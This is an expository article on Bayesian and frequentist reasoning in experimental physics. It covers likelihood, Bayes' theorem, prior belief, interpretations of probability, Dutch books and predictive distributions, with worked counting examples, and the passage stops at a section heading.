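# Bayesian and frequentist reasoning in experimental physics: inference, prediction and the role of prior belief

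## How physicists use probability to draw conclusions from data

Physicists run experiments to measure quantities they cannot observe directly, such as the mass of a particle or the rate of a rare decay, and to test theories. The results are rarely conclusive, because repeating an experiment gives somewhat different data. Conditions vary slightly, and the underlying quantum processes are random. Physicists therefore state their conclusions in terms of probability, but they disagree about what probability means. Frequentists assign probabilities only to the outcomes of repeatable experiments, and they judge a statistical method by how often it errs over many uses. Bayesians also use probability to describe how strongly a person believes a statement, so they can assign a probability to a theory being true and revise it as data come in.

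Particle physicists have historically favoured frequentist methods, while astrophysicists and cosmologists more often use Bayesian ones, according to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026). In *Practical statistics for particle physics* (2019), Roger Barlow repeats a common explanation that particle physicists are used to large collections of similar collisions, while cosmologists have only one universe.

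A physicist can spend a career in the laboratory without noticing the difference between Bayesian and frequentist methods. Louis Lyons (2013), in *Bayes and Frequentism*, attributes this to the simplest kind of measurement, in which the errors follow a Gaussian curve of known width, the unknown quantity can take any value, and both methods give the same interval. The answers can differ when the quantity cannot be negative, as with a mass, or when a rare process yields small whole-number counts. Robert Cousins (2018), in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, points out that the choice of foundation changes the numerical results in statistics, whereas a physicist can calculate in quantum mechanics without settling what the wave function is.

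### A counting experiment and its likelihood

Take a detector that records the showers of particles set off by cosmic rays of extreme energy, above $10^{20}$ electron volts. Such showers are rare, and the detector catches a handful in a year. If they arrive independently of one another and at a constant average rate, the probability of counting $n$ of them in a year follows the Poisson formula

$$P(n\mid\mu)=\frac{\mu^{n}e^{-\mu}}{n!}$$

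where $\mu$ is the average number per year and the vertical bar means "given". For $\mu=3$ the formula yields 0.05 for no showers, 0.15 for one, 0.22 for two, 0.22 again for three and 0.17 for four. Over all possible counts the probabilities add up to 1.

A formula like this, which gives the probability of each possible observation for each value of the unknown quantities, is a statistical model, and the unknown quantities are its parameters. This model has only one parameter, $\mu$. Cousins (2020) points out in *What is the likelihood function* that models at the Large Hadron Collider can have hundreds or thousands. Many of these describe the apparatus, such as how much light a crystal gives off when an electron of a certain energy hits it. The reliability of any conclusion drawn with a model depends on how accurate the model is.

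Now suppose the year ends with three showers. The count is no longer open but $\mu$ still is, so one puts $n=3$ into the formula and lets $\mu$ vary:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mu)=\frac{\mu^{3}e^{-\mu}}{6}$$

This is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data as a function of the parameter. It is 0.06 at $\mu=1$, 0.18 at $\mu=2$, 0.22 at $\mu=3$, 0.14 at $\mu=5$ and 0.008 at $\mu=10$. It peaks at $\mu=3$, and physicists usually report the value at the peak as their best estimate. Likelihood ratios are also useful for comparing parameter values. The observed count was about thirty times more probable under an average of 3 than under an average of 10.

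Each height on the curve is the probability of the same observation, three showers, under a different assumption about the rate $\mu$. These probabilities need not add up to any particular total, and the curve does not show how probability is spread over $\mu$. The area under it between 2 and 4 is therefore not the probability that the true rate lies there.

The mistake is especially easy to make with this curve because its total area is exactly 1. But a physicist could equally describe the showers by the average waiting time between them, $\tau=1/\mu$. This changes nothing physical, and the likelihood of a waiting time of a third of a year is 0.22, the same as for three showers a year. The total area, however, is now 1/6, and rates between 2 and 4 account for 31 percent of it, down from 42 percent. The height of a real probability density would change to compensate for the stretching of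 the axis, so the probability of the interval would stay the same. Lyons denies that a likelihood is a probability density because it does not adjust in this way. The statistician Ronald Fisher chose the word "likelihood" in the 1920s to keep the two ideas apart, although "likelihood" and "probability" are near-synonyms in everyday English.

### Two meanings of probability

For a frequentist, the probability of an outcome is the fraction of trials in which it occurs, in the limit of a very large number of trials under essentially identical conditions. A muon has a probability of 0.37 of surviving for 2.2 microseconds because, as Barlow puts it, about 368 muons out of 1,000 will remain after that time. This definition gives no useful probability that the cosmic-ray rate lies between 2 and 4 showers a year, because the rate is a fixed number that is either in that range or not. It also gives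 no probability that the Higgs boson exists, or that the first astronaut to land on Mars will return alive.

Bayesians take probability to be a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person with given information expects something to be true. Two people can therefore assign different probabilities to the same thing without either making a mistake. Lyons imagines tossing a coin and asking someone else for the probability of heads. The other person says 50 percent. Lyons, who has peeked and seen tails, says 0, or perhaps 20 percent if he only caught a glimpse. Probability in this sense applies to the cosmic-ray rate, the Higgs boson and the astronaut alike. In *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics*, Giulio D'Agostini (1995) remarks that most physicists already talk this way. They will say that the top quark's mass lies in some range with 95 percent probability, even though they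 believe probability is correctly defined as a frequency.

Scientists and philosophers disagree about whether belief is a suitable foundation for science. The Particle Data Group's review, the standard handbook for particle physicists, does not favor either approach. Its chapter *Statistics* (Cowan and Lista, 2025) gives both definitions of probability and notes that the two approaches often produce similar numbers even though they answer different questions.

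### Bayes' theorem

The formula that carries Bayes's name belongs to both schools. Write $P(A\mid B)$ for the probability of $A$ given that $B$ is true. The probability that $A$ and $B$ are both true can be worked out in either order:

$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A\mid B)\,P(B)=P(B\mid A)\,P(A)$$

Dividing by $P(B)$ gives the theorem:

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(B\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The denominator adds the probability that $B$ occurs with $A$ to the probability that it occurs without $A$: $P(B)=P(B\mid A)P(A)+P(B\mid\text{not }A)P(\text{not }A)$. Bayes' theorem is undisputed because it follows from the rules that probabilities obey under either definition.

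Cousins makes the point with an example in which every probability is a frequency. Quarks knocked out in a collision show up in the detector as jets, narrow sprays of particles, and physicists often want the jets that come from bottom quarks, or b-jets. They write an algorithm to tag likely b-jets, then measure how often it tags a true b-jet (its efficiency) and how often it wrongly tags another kind of jet. They cannot calculate the purity of the sample, the fraction of tagged jets that really are b-jets, from these two rates alone. They also need to know how common b-jets are among all jets.

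Purity depends strongly on the proportion of b-jets in the sample, as an invented example shows. Suppose the algorithm tags 70 percent of b-jets and 1 percent of other jets, and 500 of 10,000 jets are b-jets. It tags 350 b-jets and 95 others, so the purity is 350 out of 445, or 79 percent. If only 50 of the 10,000 are b-jets, it tags 35 of them and about 100 others, so the purity falls to 26 percent, while the efficiency is still 70 percent. Confusing efficiency with purity means confusing $P(B\mid A)$ with $P(A\mid B)$. Experienced data analysts seldom make this mistake with jets, so Cousins recommends keeping the example in mind for cases where the mistake is easier to make.

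A frequentist can accept every step, since the share of b-jets is a frequency. For this reason, Cousins finds it silly when physicists offer such examples as arguments for Bayesian statistics. He quotes the statistician Bradley Efron, who told a physicists' meeting in 2003 that "using Bayes' rule does not make one a Bayesian; *always* using it does".

### A prediction of three events, and none seen

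The schools disagree when $A$ is a theory. In another of Cousins's examples, a theory predicts that an experiment will record 3.0 events on average. The experiment has no background, meaning that nothing else can produce an event, so if the theory is false the count must be zero. The experiment records no events. If the theory is true, the probability of that result is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, by the Poisson formula. How probable is the theory, given this result?

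As with the jets, the information so far is not enough. Bayes' theorem also needs $p$, the probability that the theory was true before anyone looked at the data:

$$P(\text{theory}\mid 0\text{ events})=\frac{0.05\,p}{0.05\,p+1\times(1-p)}=\frac{0.05\,p}{1-0.95\,p}$$

Here $p$ is the prior probability and the result is the posterior probability. The prior can only be a degree of belief, which varies from person to person. It cannot be a frequency, because there is no large collection of universes with the theory true in a known fraction of them.

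| Prior probability | Posterior probability | Odds on the theory before | Odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 999 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.048 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 1 to 99 | 1 to 1,980 |

Cousins's example of a theory with a prior close to 1 is the Standard Model, and his example of a low prior is a sceptic's view of a speculative theory of large extra dimensions. When data count against a theory, a physicist who was nearly sure of it stays nearly sure and suspects bad luck, while a sceptic has even less reason to believe it than before.

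The odds columns show that the data divide all three readers' odds by 20, the ratio of the observed result's probabilities under the two hypotheses. D'Agostini (2020), in *The Gauss' Bayes Factor*, values this way of writing the theorem because it separates the prior, on which opinions may vary widely, from a factor on which people usually agree much more.

The factor of 20 still depends on the assumption that the only alternative is a world in which no events can occur. If the rival theory predicted one event on average, the probability of seeing none would be 0.37, and a reader who began at even odds would end with a probability of 0.12 for the theory being tested, instead of 0.048. Cousins notes that a full Bayesian calculation requires a list of all possible hypotheses, including those nobody has thought of yet. He says frequentists face a similar difficulty, because they may have to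 specify what they would have done about surprising results that never occurred.

Given the same data, a frequentist reports 0.05, the probability of seeing no event if the theory is true. He can add that a rule of rejecting the theory whenever no event appears would reject a true theory in 5 percent of experiments. He assigns no probability to the theory itself, so he needs no prior. Interpreting the 0.05 as a 5 percent chance that the theory is true is a mistake that journalists and scientists also make with p-values. A 5 percent probability would be right only for someone whose prior probability for the theory was about 51 percent.

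### Estimating, testing, predicting and deciding

"Drawing conclusions" covers several tasks, and an answer to one of them does not serve for another. With three showers in a year, the estimate of the rate is 3, and an approximate 68 percent confidence interval runs from 1.58 to 5.08, in the version that Cousins reads off the likelihood. (What the 68 percent refers to is a matter of its own.)

Physicists also use probability to test whether a hypothesis is tenable. Suppose other processes imitate such showers 0.5 times a year on average. The probability of three or more imitations in one year is then 1.4 percent, and a physicist has to judge whether imitation is still a believable explanation. Frequentists work with probabilities of this kind, whereas Bayesians try to calculate the probability of each hypothesis. Their estimates tend to converge as data accumulate, but their test results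 can disagree sharply no matter how large the sample is.

Prediction concerns what the detector will record next year. If the average were known to be exactly 3, the Poisson formula would give the probability of each possible count. Because the average is uncertain, a forecast has to allow for that uncertainty as well as the random scatter of the count.

A decision depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be, which no amount of data can establish. Cousins (2025), in *Statistics in Theory*, supposes that a physicist's belief in a theory has dropped to 1 percent, and that she must choose between announcing that the theory is false and taking more data. If she announces and is wrong, her reputation suffers. If she waits and the theory is false, a competing experiment may announce first. Because she considers the theory 99 times as likely to be false as true, she does better on average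 by announcing only if a false announcement would hurt her less than 99 times as much as being beaten to a correct one. Two physicists with identical beliefs can thus rightly choose differently. Particle physicists seldom carry out such calculations formally; by tradition they report the result and stop well short of the decision. Cousins warns that the "accept" and "reject" of textbook hypothesis tests are too simple a basis for such decisions.

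### From Laplace to the physicists' debate

Thomas Bayes, an English minister, solved a special case of the problem in an essay published in 1763, after his death. Pierre-Simon Laplace treated it far more fully from 1774 on, giving all values of the unknown equal prior probability, and Carl Friedrich Gauss made the same assumption in his 1809 book on the orbits of planets and comets. D'Agostini found in that book a theorem for comparing two equally probable hypotheses by the probability that each gave to an observation. Nineteenth-century critics attacked the equal priors, but nobody offered a workable alternative, according to *When Did Bayesian Inference Become “Bayesian”?* (Fienberg, 2006). The method, then called "inverse probability", remained respectable until the 1920s, when the work of Fisher and then Jerzy Neyman eclipsed it, according to *R. A. Fisher on the History of Inverse Probability*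 (Zabell, 1989). Fisher introduced likelihood in 1922 and popularised significance tests in a 1925 book. Neyman and Egon Pearson developed a theory of hypothesis testing, to which Neyman added confidence intervals in 1937. Harold Jeffreys, a physicist at Cambridge, argued with Fisher in print in the early 1930s and published a complete system of inverse probability in 1939. The label "Bayesian" caught on only in the 1950s, and Bayesians then began to call everyone else's methods "frequentist". Among particle physicists, the argument began in earnest in 1995. *Why Isn't Every Physicist a Bayesian?* (Cousins, 1995) explained why most particle physicists analysed data in the classical way and predicted that they would continue to do so, while D'Agostini, in lecture notes for students in Rome and Hamburg, urged them to abandon the frequency definition. In January 2000 CERN, the European particle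 physics laboratory, held a workshop on confidence limits, which was the first conference for high-energy physicists devoted entirely to statistical data analysis, according to CERN Courier's *Physicists brim with confidence* (2000). The organisers had planned for a small group of specialists, but 136 people filled the room and the rest had to use a video link.

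## Degree of belief, physical chance and frequency

A charged kaon, a short-lived particle, decays into a muon and a neutrino with a probability of about 64 percent. A physicist who says this might mean that about 64 percent of the charged kaons recorded so far decayed this way, which is a frequency. She might mean that every charged kaon has a tendency of that strength to decay this way, whether or not anyone records its decay, which is a chance, or propensity. Or she might mean that she is as confident that the next one will decay this way as she would be of drawing a white ball from a bag of 64 white and 36 black ones, which is a degree of belief.

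For kaons the three numbers are nearly equal, so physicists rarely need to say which one they mean. Kolmogorov's axioms, the standard rules of probability, require only that probabilities are never negative, that a certain event has probability 1, and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add, so they do not determine which number is meant either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that lengths and areas obey the same rules once they are scaled to a total of 1.

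### Six boxes and an open one

D'Agostini, in *Probability, Propensity and Probability of Propensities (and of Probabilities)* (2016), distinguishes the three meanings using a game he plays with audiences. Six boxes each hold five balls, which are black or white. The first box has no white balls, the second has one, and so on up to five. He takes a box at random, and nobody may ever look inside, just as nobody can inspect an electron directly to learn its mass.

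How probable is it that a ball drawn from this box will be white? His audiences promptly answer one half, and the calculation agrees:

$$\frac{1}{6}\left(0+\frac{1}{5}+\frac{2}{5}+\frac{3}{5}+\frac{4}{5}+1\right)=\frac{1}{2}$$

He then shows them an open box with five white balls and five black ones. The probability of white is again one half, but here it is the box's known propensity to yield white. The closed box has a propensity of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent, and its probability of one half is an average over these. One half cannot be the closed box's propensity, because no box of five balls is half white.

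D'Agostini next offers an imaginary prize for drawing white and asks which box people would rather draw from. Most scientists see no reason to prefer either. In other audiences, including people with very responsible jobs, many people, often a majority, choose the open box. He then offers the prize for drawing black instead, and those who chose the open box choose it again.

D'Agostini considers this irrational. Anyone who picks the open box because white is likelier there must believe that the closed box gives white less than half the time. That person must then believe that the closed box gives black more than half the time, and should choose it when the prize is for drawing black. Daniel Ellsberg described this pattern, now called the Ellsberg paradox, in 1961. D'Agostini's listeners usually change their minds when he points out that drawing from a random box is equivalent to drawing from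 all thirty balls, of which fifteen are white.

His reasoning assumes that people choose the box they think is more likely to win. They might instead consider the boxes equally good and still dislike betting on unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. That defence is more persuasive in Ellsberg's version, where nobody tells the players how the hidden urn was filled, than here, where they can work out the odds. The boxes do differ if the prize requires drawing two whites in a row, with the first ball put back before the second draw. The probability is then 0.25 for the open box and 0.37 for the closed one.

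### Is the probability in the box?

Suppose the first ball drawn from the closed box is white, and D'Agostini puts it back. The players should now give white a probability of 73 percent on the next draw, because boxes with more white balls have become more credible. The box still contains the same five balls, so a physical property such as its weight could not have changed. D'Agostini concludes that the probability is not a physical property of the box. Someone who arrives late and hasn't heard about the white ball should still say 50 percent.

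D'Agostini (2000), in *Role and meaning of subjective probability*, also challenges anyone who accepts the 73 percent but insists that probability is frequency. If the players kept drawing from this box forever, the share of white would settle near 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent, never near 73 percent.

A frequentist can answer by repeating the whole game, including the choice of box. Among the games in which the first ball is white, the second will be white in about 73 percent. The number is therefore a frequency of games, not of draws from one box. D'Agostini's argument shows that the 73 percent is not a property of the box, but it does not by itself show that the number is a belief. The frequentist's answer works because somebody picked the box at random. It does not work for the top quark's mass, because nobody picked the mass at random and so there is no larger game to repeat.

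### Propensity and the Principal Principle

The contents of the closed box still give it a definite tendency to yield white. In 2000 D'Agostini warned that such a "physical probability" could easily become a misleading, "metaphysical" idea. By 2016 he was willing to treat this tendency, which he called propensity, as a parameter of a physical model, much like a mass. The philosopher Karl Popper made the term famous, but D'Agostini, who thinks Popper is overrated, chose it because people seldom use it in ordinary conversation.

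His physical example is the kaon. Particle physicists call the fraction of decays that yield particular products a branching ratio, and he quotes $63.56\pm0.11$ percent for a muon and a neutrino and $20.67\pm0.08$ percent for two pions. On his reading, the branching ratio is a propensity of the particle, and the $\pm0.11$ describes how uncertain physicists are about its value. They can therefore assign probabilities to the possible values, which he calls "probabilities of propensities". To predict a single event $E$, one averages over them:

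$$P(E)=\sum_i \pi_i\,P(\pi_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is a possible propensity and $P(\pi_i)$ is the degree of belief that it is the true one. The calculation for the closed box used this formula, with each $P(\pi_i)$ equal to 1/6. If D'Agostini had removed the all-black box before choosing, the average would have been 3/5. For the open box the sum has a single term, so the resulting degree of belief equals the propensity.

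Many probabilities do not describe a propensity. A box has no tendency to be the one with two white balls, and a black hole has no tendency to have a mass in a certain range. A 90 percent probability that the box is that one, or that the mass is in that range, can only be a degree of belief.

The averaging formula also assumes that someone who knows that the propensity is $\pi$ should believe in the event to degree $\pi$. The philosopher David Lewis named this rule the Principal Principle in 1980. The encyclopedia entry *Probability and Chance* points out that believing a hurricane has a high physical probability is different from confidently expecting one, so some principle has to lead from the first to the second. Lewis restricted the rule to people with no more direct information about the outcome, so a physicist who has already seen the muon's track should not keep a 64 percent degree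 of belief. D'Agostini had thought the rule too obvious to need a name, and read Lewis only when his own paper was nearly finished.

Some Bayesians reject propensities altogether. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes (1990) attributes them to the "Mind Projection Fallacy", his term for mistaking one's own ignorance for a property of nature. He extends the charge to quantum theory, where most physicists accept that nothing determines when an individual particle decays. He argues that no experiment could show that a cause does not exist, only that nobody has found one. A deterministic computer program could produce counts that follow the Poisson formula, and an observer who did not know the program would have almost no chance of discovering it from them.

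This is correct about Poisson counts, but quantum physics has stronger evidence. Experiments on entangled particles, inspired by a theorem of John Bell, conflict with any theory in which hidden causes act only locally and do not depend on the experimenters' choice of settings. Deterministic theories remain possible, but only without one of those assumptions. D'Agostini does not take sides. A physicist who knows only the branching ratio should expect a decay to the same degree whether or not it has a hidden cause.

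### What Bernoulli's theorem establishes

Propensities and beliefs would be of little use to experimenters if they had no connection with counts. The connection is a theorem by Jakob Bernoulli, published in 1713. Take $n$ independent trials, each with the same probability $p$ of success, and let $f_n$ be the fraction that succeed. The expected value of $f_n$ is $p$, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and for any margin $\varepsilon>0$, however small,

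$$P\left(|f_n-p|>\varepsilon\right)\to 0\quad\text{as } n\to\infty$$

If 10,000 kaons each have a 64 percent probability of decaying into a muon and a neutrino, a physicist should expect about 6,400 such decays, with a standard deviation of 48. In 100,000 tosses of a fair coin, the fraction of heads has a 4.6 percent probability of differing from one half by more than about 0.003.

Under the law of large numbers, 100,000 heads in a row are extremely improbable but still possible. The law does not force frequencies towards probabilities. D'Agostini blames the idea that it does for the belief among lottery players that numbers which have not come up for a while are more likely to come up soon.

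Using the theorem to define probability as frequency leads to a regress. The physicist Harrison Prosper, in *Bayesian Analysis*, notes that "probability" occurs twice in the theorem, once for the individual trial and once for the conclusion about the long run. If both are frequencies, the second is a frequency in a series of long runs. Showing that this frequency converges requires the theorem again, and so on. Richard von Mises, the best-known advocate of the frequency definition, instead took the existence of a limiting frequency as an axiom.

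The theorem's conditions also explain why a player can give white a probability of 73 percent on each of the next thousand draws without being confident that about 730 will be white. For someone who does not know the contents of the box, the draws are not independent, because each one gives information about the next.

D'Agostini (1999), in *Teaching statistics in the physics curriculum*, distinguishes a past frequency, which is known data, from a probability, which is a present belief, and from a future frequency, which is an unknown number whose possible values each have a probability. A past frequency can be excellent evidence for a probability, but the two are not the same.

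### Bets that lose whatever happens

Anyone who interprets probability as belief must explain why beliefs should obey the rules of probability. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, based their explanations on bets. Suppose a ticket pays \$1 if a statement is true and nothing otherwise. A person's degree of belief in the statement is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket.

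Now imagine a physicist who believes to degree 0.64 that a kaon will decay into a muon and a neutrino, and to degree 0.21 that it will decay into two pions, but only to degree 0.80 that it will do one or the other. The rules require 0.85. A bookmaker sells her the two separate tickets for \$0.85 in total and buys from her a ticket on "one or the other" for \$0.80. She is down five cents before the kaon decays, and she stays there:

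| The kaon decays into | Her two tickets pay her | She pays the bookmaker | Her final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A muon and a neutrino | \$1 | \$1 | \$0.05 |
| Two pions | \$1 | \$1 | \$0.05 |
| Anything else | \$0 | \$0 | \$0.05 |

A set of bets like this is a Dutch book, and de Finetti called beliefs incoherent if they allow one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows, for each axiom, how to construct bets that guarantee a loss to someone whose prices violate it. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no finite set of such bets guarantees a loss to someone whose prices obey the axioms.

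The obvious objection is that she can refuse to bet. The philosopher Alan Hájek adds that her incoherent beliefs would guarantee her a profit if the bookmaker took the other side of every bet, which he calls a "Czech book". He proposes repairing the argument by assuming that people accept bets they consider favourable as well as those they consider exactly fair. David Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, makes the more basic objection that the argument derives a rule about beliefs from facts about preferences, which may have nothing to do with whether the beliefs are reasonable. The same doubt applies to the Ellsberg choices.

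Ramsey and de Finetti thought of incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, which is a better reason to avoid it than the lost money. The two separate tickets together pay exactly what the combined ticket pays, so the physicist has put two prices on the same thing, and the loss only makes this visible. This helps with the objection about the bookmaker, but coherence is still a very demanding standard because it requires complete certainty about every logical truth, including those nobody has proved.

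D'Agostini treats the bets as virtual. A person can be 99.9999 percent sure of something and still sensibly refuse to stake \$999,999 against \$1 on it. Some bets also can't be settled. Laplace put the odds at 11,000 to 1 that an estimate of Saturn's mass was right to within one percent, but no one could have settled that bet with certainty. D'Agostini notes that de Finetti's strictest followers reject such probabilities for this reason, as frequentists also do.

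### Cox's derivation

The American physicist Richard Cox arrived at the same rules in 1946 without mentioning money. He assumed that a real number can represent how plausible a statement is, given some information. He also assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B once A is granted. Call this last relationship $F$. Since "(A and B) and C" is the same statement as "A and (B and C)", working out its plausibility in either order must give the same answer:

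$$F(F(x,y),z)=F(x,F(y,z))$$

If $F$ satisfies this equation and is smooth and increasing, one can always rescale the plausibilities so that $F$ becomes ordinary multiplication, which gives the product rule behind Bayes' theorem. By a similar argument about "not A", the rescaled plausibilities of a statement and its denial add up to 1.

Critics question the first assumption most, that plausibility can be measured on a single scale. A person may have no opinion about whether proton decay is more plausible than rain in Rome next Tuesday, but a single scale requires her to have one. The argument also has a technical gap. In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern constructed a counterexample with finitely many statements, whose plausibilities satisfy Cox's conditions but cannot be rescaled into probabilities. Ruling out such cases requires the further assumption that there are enough statements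 for their plausibilities to fill the scale.

Neither Cox nor de Finetti says which probabilities to start with. Marcus Appleby observes in *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing* that someone who was absolutely certain a coin was fair, and still thinks so after 1,000 heads in a row, is not being inconsistent.

### Professed frequentism, practised subjectivism

In *Bayesian Reasoning Versus Conventional Statistics in High Energy Physics*, D'Agostini (1998) also appeals to how physicists behave. He reports that when asked what probability is, particle physicists give the frequency definition, and they object, sometimes violently, to "degree of belief". Yet they readily give a probability for a range of top quark masses, as he had noted in 1995, and no one answers that the mass is a constant and the question makes no sense. He calls this "professed frequentism versus practiced subjectivism".

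He explains the habit with a hunter, who stands for the true value, and his dog, which stands for the measurement. The dog has a 50 percent probability of being within 100 metres of the hunter. When people see the dog and are asked where the hunter is, everyone says that he is within 100 metres of the dog, with 50 percent probability. This is right only if the hunter was equally likely to be anywhere in the forest and the dog has no favourite direction, conditions people accept as soon as someone mentions them. On this account, physicists apply Bayes' theorem without noticing. They use prior beliefs openly in the laboratory, for instance when a supervisor sees a strange result and suspects that the student has made a mistake.

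This is one physicist's report of many conversations, not a survey, though Prosper has a similar impression of his colleagues. It is good evidence that physicists want to assign probabilities to hypotheses, but it doesn't show that they are justified in doing so, since people can agree on a way of speaking and still be wrong.

### The case for frequency

Frequentists can point out that physicists check their probabilities by counting. Louis Vervoort (2026) argues in *A unified interpretation of probability* that scientists measure every experimental probability as a relative frequency, including those that quantum theory gives as the square of a wave function.

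D'Agostini quotes a critic who warned Bayesians that they would have to explain how they handle quantum probabilities. He replies that these are also measures of how strongly to expect an outcome, and that physicists run experiments to learn about masses and couplings, not to guess the next signal from the detector. His reply explains how to use a branching ratio but doesn't explain what one is, since kaons decayed in the same proportions long before anyone held beliefs about them. He later concedes this point by accepting propensities, but a frequentist can still argue that a propensity means nothing beyond the frequencies it leads to.

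A second complaint is that beliefs differ between people, while a measurement should not depend on who made it. Appleby, though a Bayesian, concedes much of this. He imagines that Alice needs ten heads in a row to be convinced that a coin is biased and Bob needs fifty, and he sees no basis for calling either uniquely correct. D'Agostini answers that "subjective" does not mean "arbitrary", because coherent people with the same information will often agree, as they do about the boxes. Frequent agreement may not be enough for a result at the edge of knowledge. But frequentists also make choices. Prosper points out that an experiment is usually performed once, so the physicist has to imagine the series of repetitions to which it belongs. Another physicist could legitimately imagine a different series.

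Jerzy Neyman objected that a prior probability for an unknown constant "has no meaning", because a constant of nature does not vary. Prosper thinks this misunderstands Bayesians, who agree that the top quark has one mass and use probabilities to describe what someone knows about it. Neyman's objection succeeds only if probability means frequency rather than belief, so it cannot help anyone choose between the two meanings.

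The frequency definition refers to a long series of "essentially identical" trials. Lyons reports the Bayesian objection that nobody can tell whether trials are identical in the relevant sense without already using the idea of probability. A coin tossed in exactly the same way every time would always land the same way up, so the tosses must differ in some respects. The definition becomes circular if we take the natural approach and allow only differences that leave the probability of heads unchanged. Appleby also argues that the probability cannot be the same on every toss unless each toss has one, whereas on the frequency definition only the whole series has a probability.

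Von Mises's axiom avoids the circularity by assuming that the frequency stabilises. Vervoort wants to justify this assumption by experience. He says it is among the best-confirmed facts in science that frequencies stabilise under similar conditions, and physicists can describe those conditions in physical terms by specifying the object, how the trial starts and how the result is measured. If a magnetic field has read 0.5 tesla many times and then jumps to 0.7, they look for a change in the surroundings or a fault in the magnetometer rather than give up on stable frequencies. He also avoids infinite series, which nobody can observe, and defines probability only to within a stated precision.

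This is a good answer for kaons, which quantum theory treats as exactly alike. It is less complete for coins, and for any finite run someone must still judge whether the frequency has settled or is only temporarily stable. Appleby argues that this judgement depends on prior assumptions about probability, such as that the trials are independent. Vervoort openly accepts the limitation that his definition gives numerical probabilities only to repeatable events.

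## Predicting the next observation

In D'Agostini's game, players draw balls from a closed box that they may not look inside. They can check a prediction about the next ball's colour, but never a statement about what the box contains, since D'Agostini ends the game by shuffling the unopened box back in with the other five. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* likewise distinguishes uncertainty about parameters from uncertainty about future observations, and points out that only the latter can be compared directly with new data. De Finetti went further and wanted to assign probabilities only to observable events. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, trace this view back to his work in the 1930s.

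Bayesians infer and predict in one calculation. They first use Bayes' theorem to find the posterior probability of each parameter value $\theta$, given the data $d$. They then average the model's probability for a new observation $y$ over that posterior:

$$P(y\mid d)=\sum_\theta P(y\mid\theta)\,P(\theta\mid d)$$

If $\theta$ is continuous, an integral replaces the sum. The result is the predictive distribution. D'Agostini's *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data Principles and Basic Applications* contrasts it with the likelihood, which gives the probabilities of observations for only one assumed value of $\theta$ at a time.

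### More draws from the closed box

The 73 percent that players should give to a second white ball comes from this calculation. The six boxes start out equally probable, so after one white ball the probability of each is proportional to $i$, its number of white balls. The probabilities are 0, 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. The average is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{5}\frac{i}{5}\cdot\frac{i}{15}=\frac{55}{75}=\frac{11}{15}$$

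Most of D'Agostini's players put the probability of drawing white again at 3/5 at most. 3/5 would be correct before any draw in a game without the all-black box. The players rule that box out but treat the other five as still equally probable. The all-white box is five times as likely to yield a white ball as the box with only one, so drawing white is evidence for the all-white box. D'Agostini persuades his players by asking them to imagine drawing 20, 50 or 100 white balls in a row. They would then be almost sure that they had the all-white box, and every draw must have contributed to that, including the first.

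After four white balls in a row, the probability of a fifth is 90.4 percent. Intuition now starts to err in the other direction, and D'Agostini finds that after five or six white balls people are too confident that they have the all-white box. After six, the probability that they have it is only 76 percent.

After one white ball, the probability that the next two are both white is 0.60. This is higher than the square of 11/15, which is 0.54, because the draws are not independent.

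If 5 of 20 draws are white, the box with one white ball has a probability of 69.7 percent, the box with two has 29.8 percent, and the box with three has 0.5 percent. The weighted average gives a probability of 0.262 that the next draw is white, close to the observed frequency of 0.25. The difference can be larger. D'Agostini suggests simulating 100 draws from the box with one white ball. If 24 of them are white, the frequency is 0.24, but the predictive probability is 0.201, very near the true 0.2. The predictive probability is more accurate because it takes into account that no box is 24 percent white and that the box with two white balls would rarely give as few as 24 white draws in 100.

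### Laplace's rule of succession

Physicists seldom have such a short list of possibilities. If a new detector records 5 of 20 test particles, its efficiency $p$ could be anything from 0 to 1. Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that it will record the next one if $p$ is the same in every trial, the trials are independent given $p$, and all values of $p$ are equally probable beforehand.

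With $x$ successes in $n$ trials, the posterior density is then proportional to $p^x(1-p)^{n-x}$. The integral of $p^a(1-p)^b$ from 0 to 1 is $a!\,b!/(a+b+1)!$, which supplies the normalisation:

$$f(p\mid x,n)=\frac{(n+1)!}{x!\,(n-x)!}\,p^x(1-p)^{n-x}$$

To predict the next trial, one multiplies this by $p$ and integrates again:

$$P(\text{success}\mid x,n)=\frac{(n+1)!}{x!\,(n-x)!}\cdot\frac{(x+1)!\,(n-x)!}{(n+2)!}=\frac{x+1}{n+2}$$

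The answer for the detector is 6/22, or 0.273. The rule amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

| Successes (white balls) | Observed frequency | Prediction with six boxes | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 | 1 | 0.733 | 0.667 |
| 4 in 4 | 1 | 0.904 | 0.833 |
| 5 in 20 | 0.25 | 0.262 | 0.273 |
| 24 in 100 | 0.24 | 0.201 | 0.245 |

The raw frequency is a poor forecast when data are few, because after a single white ball it would give a black one zero probability. The two Bayesian columns differ only in the player's prior beliefs. If the game had $N+1$ boxes of $N$ balls each, the prediction after one white ball would be $(2N+1)/(3N)$. This is 11/15 for five balls; for a hundred it is 0.67, almost the same as Laplace's 2/3.

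For long records the rule approaches $x/n$. D'Agostini takes this as proof that people are reasonable when they judge the future by past frequencies, provided the assumptions hold. They often do not hold for the six boxes, where a player who used the rule would be ignoring what he knows about their contents.

### The next reading of an instrument

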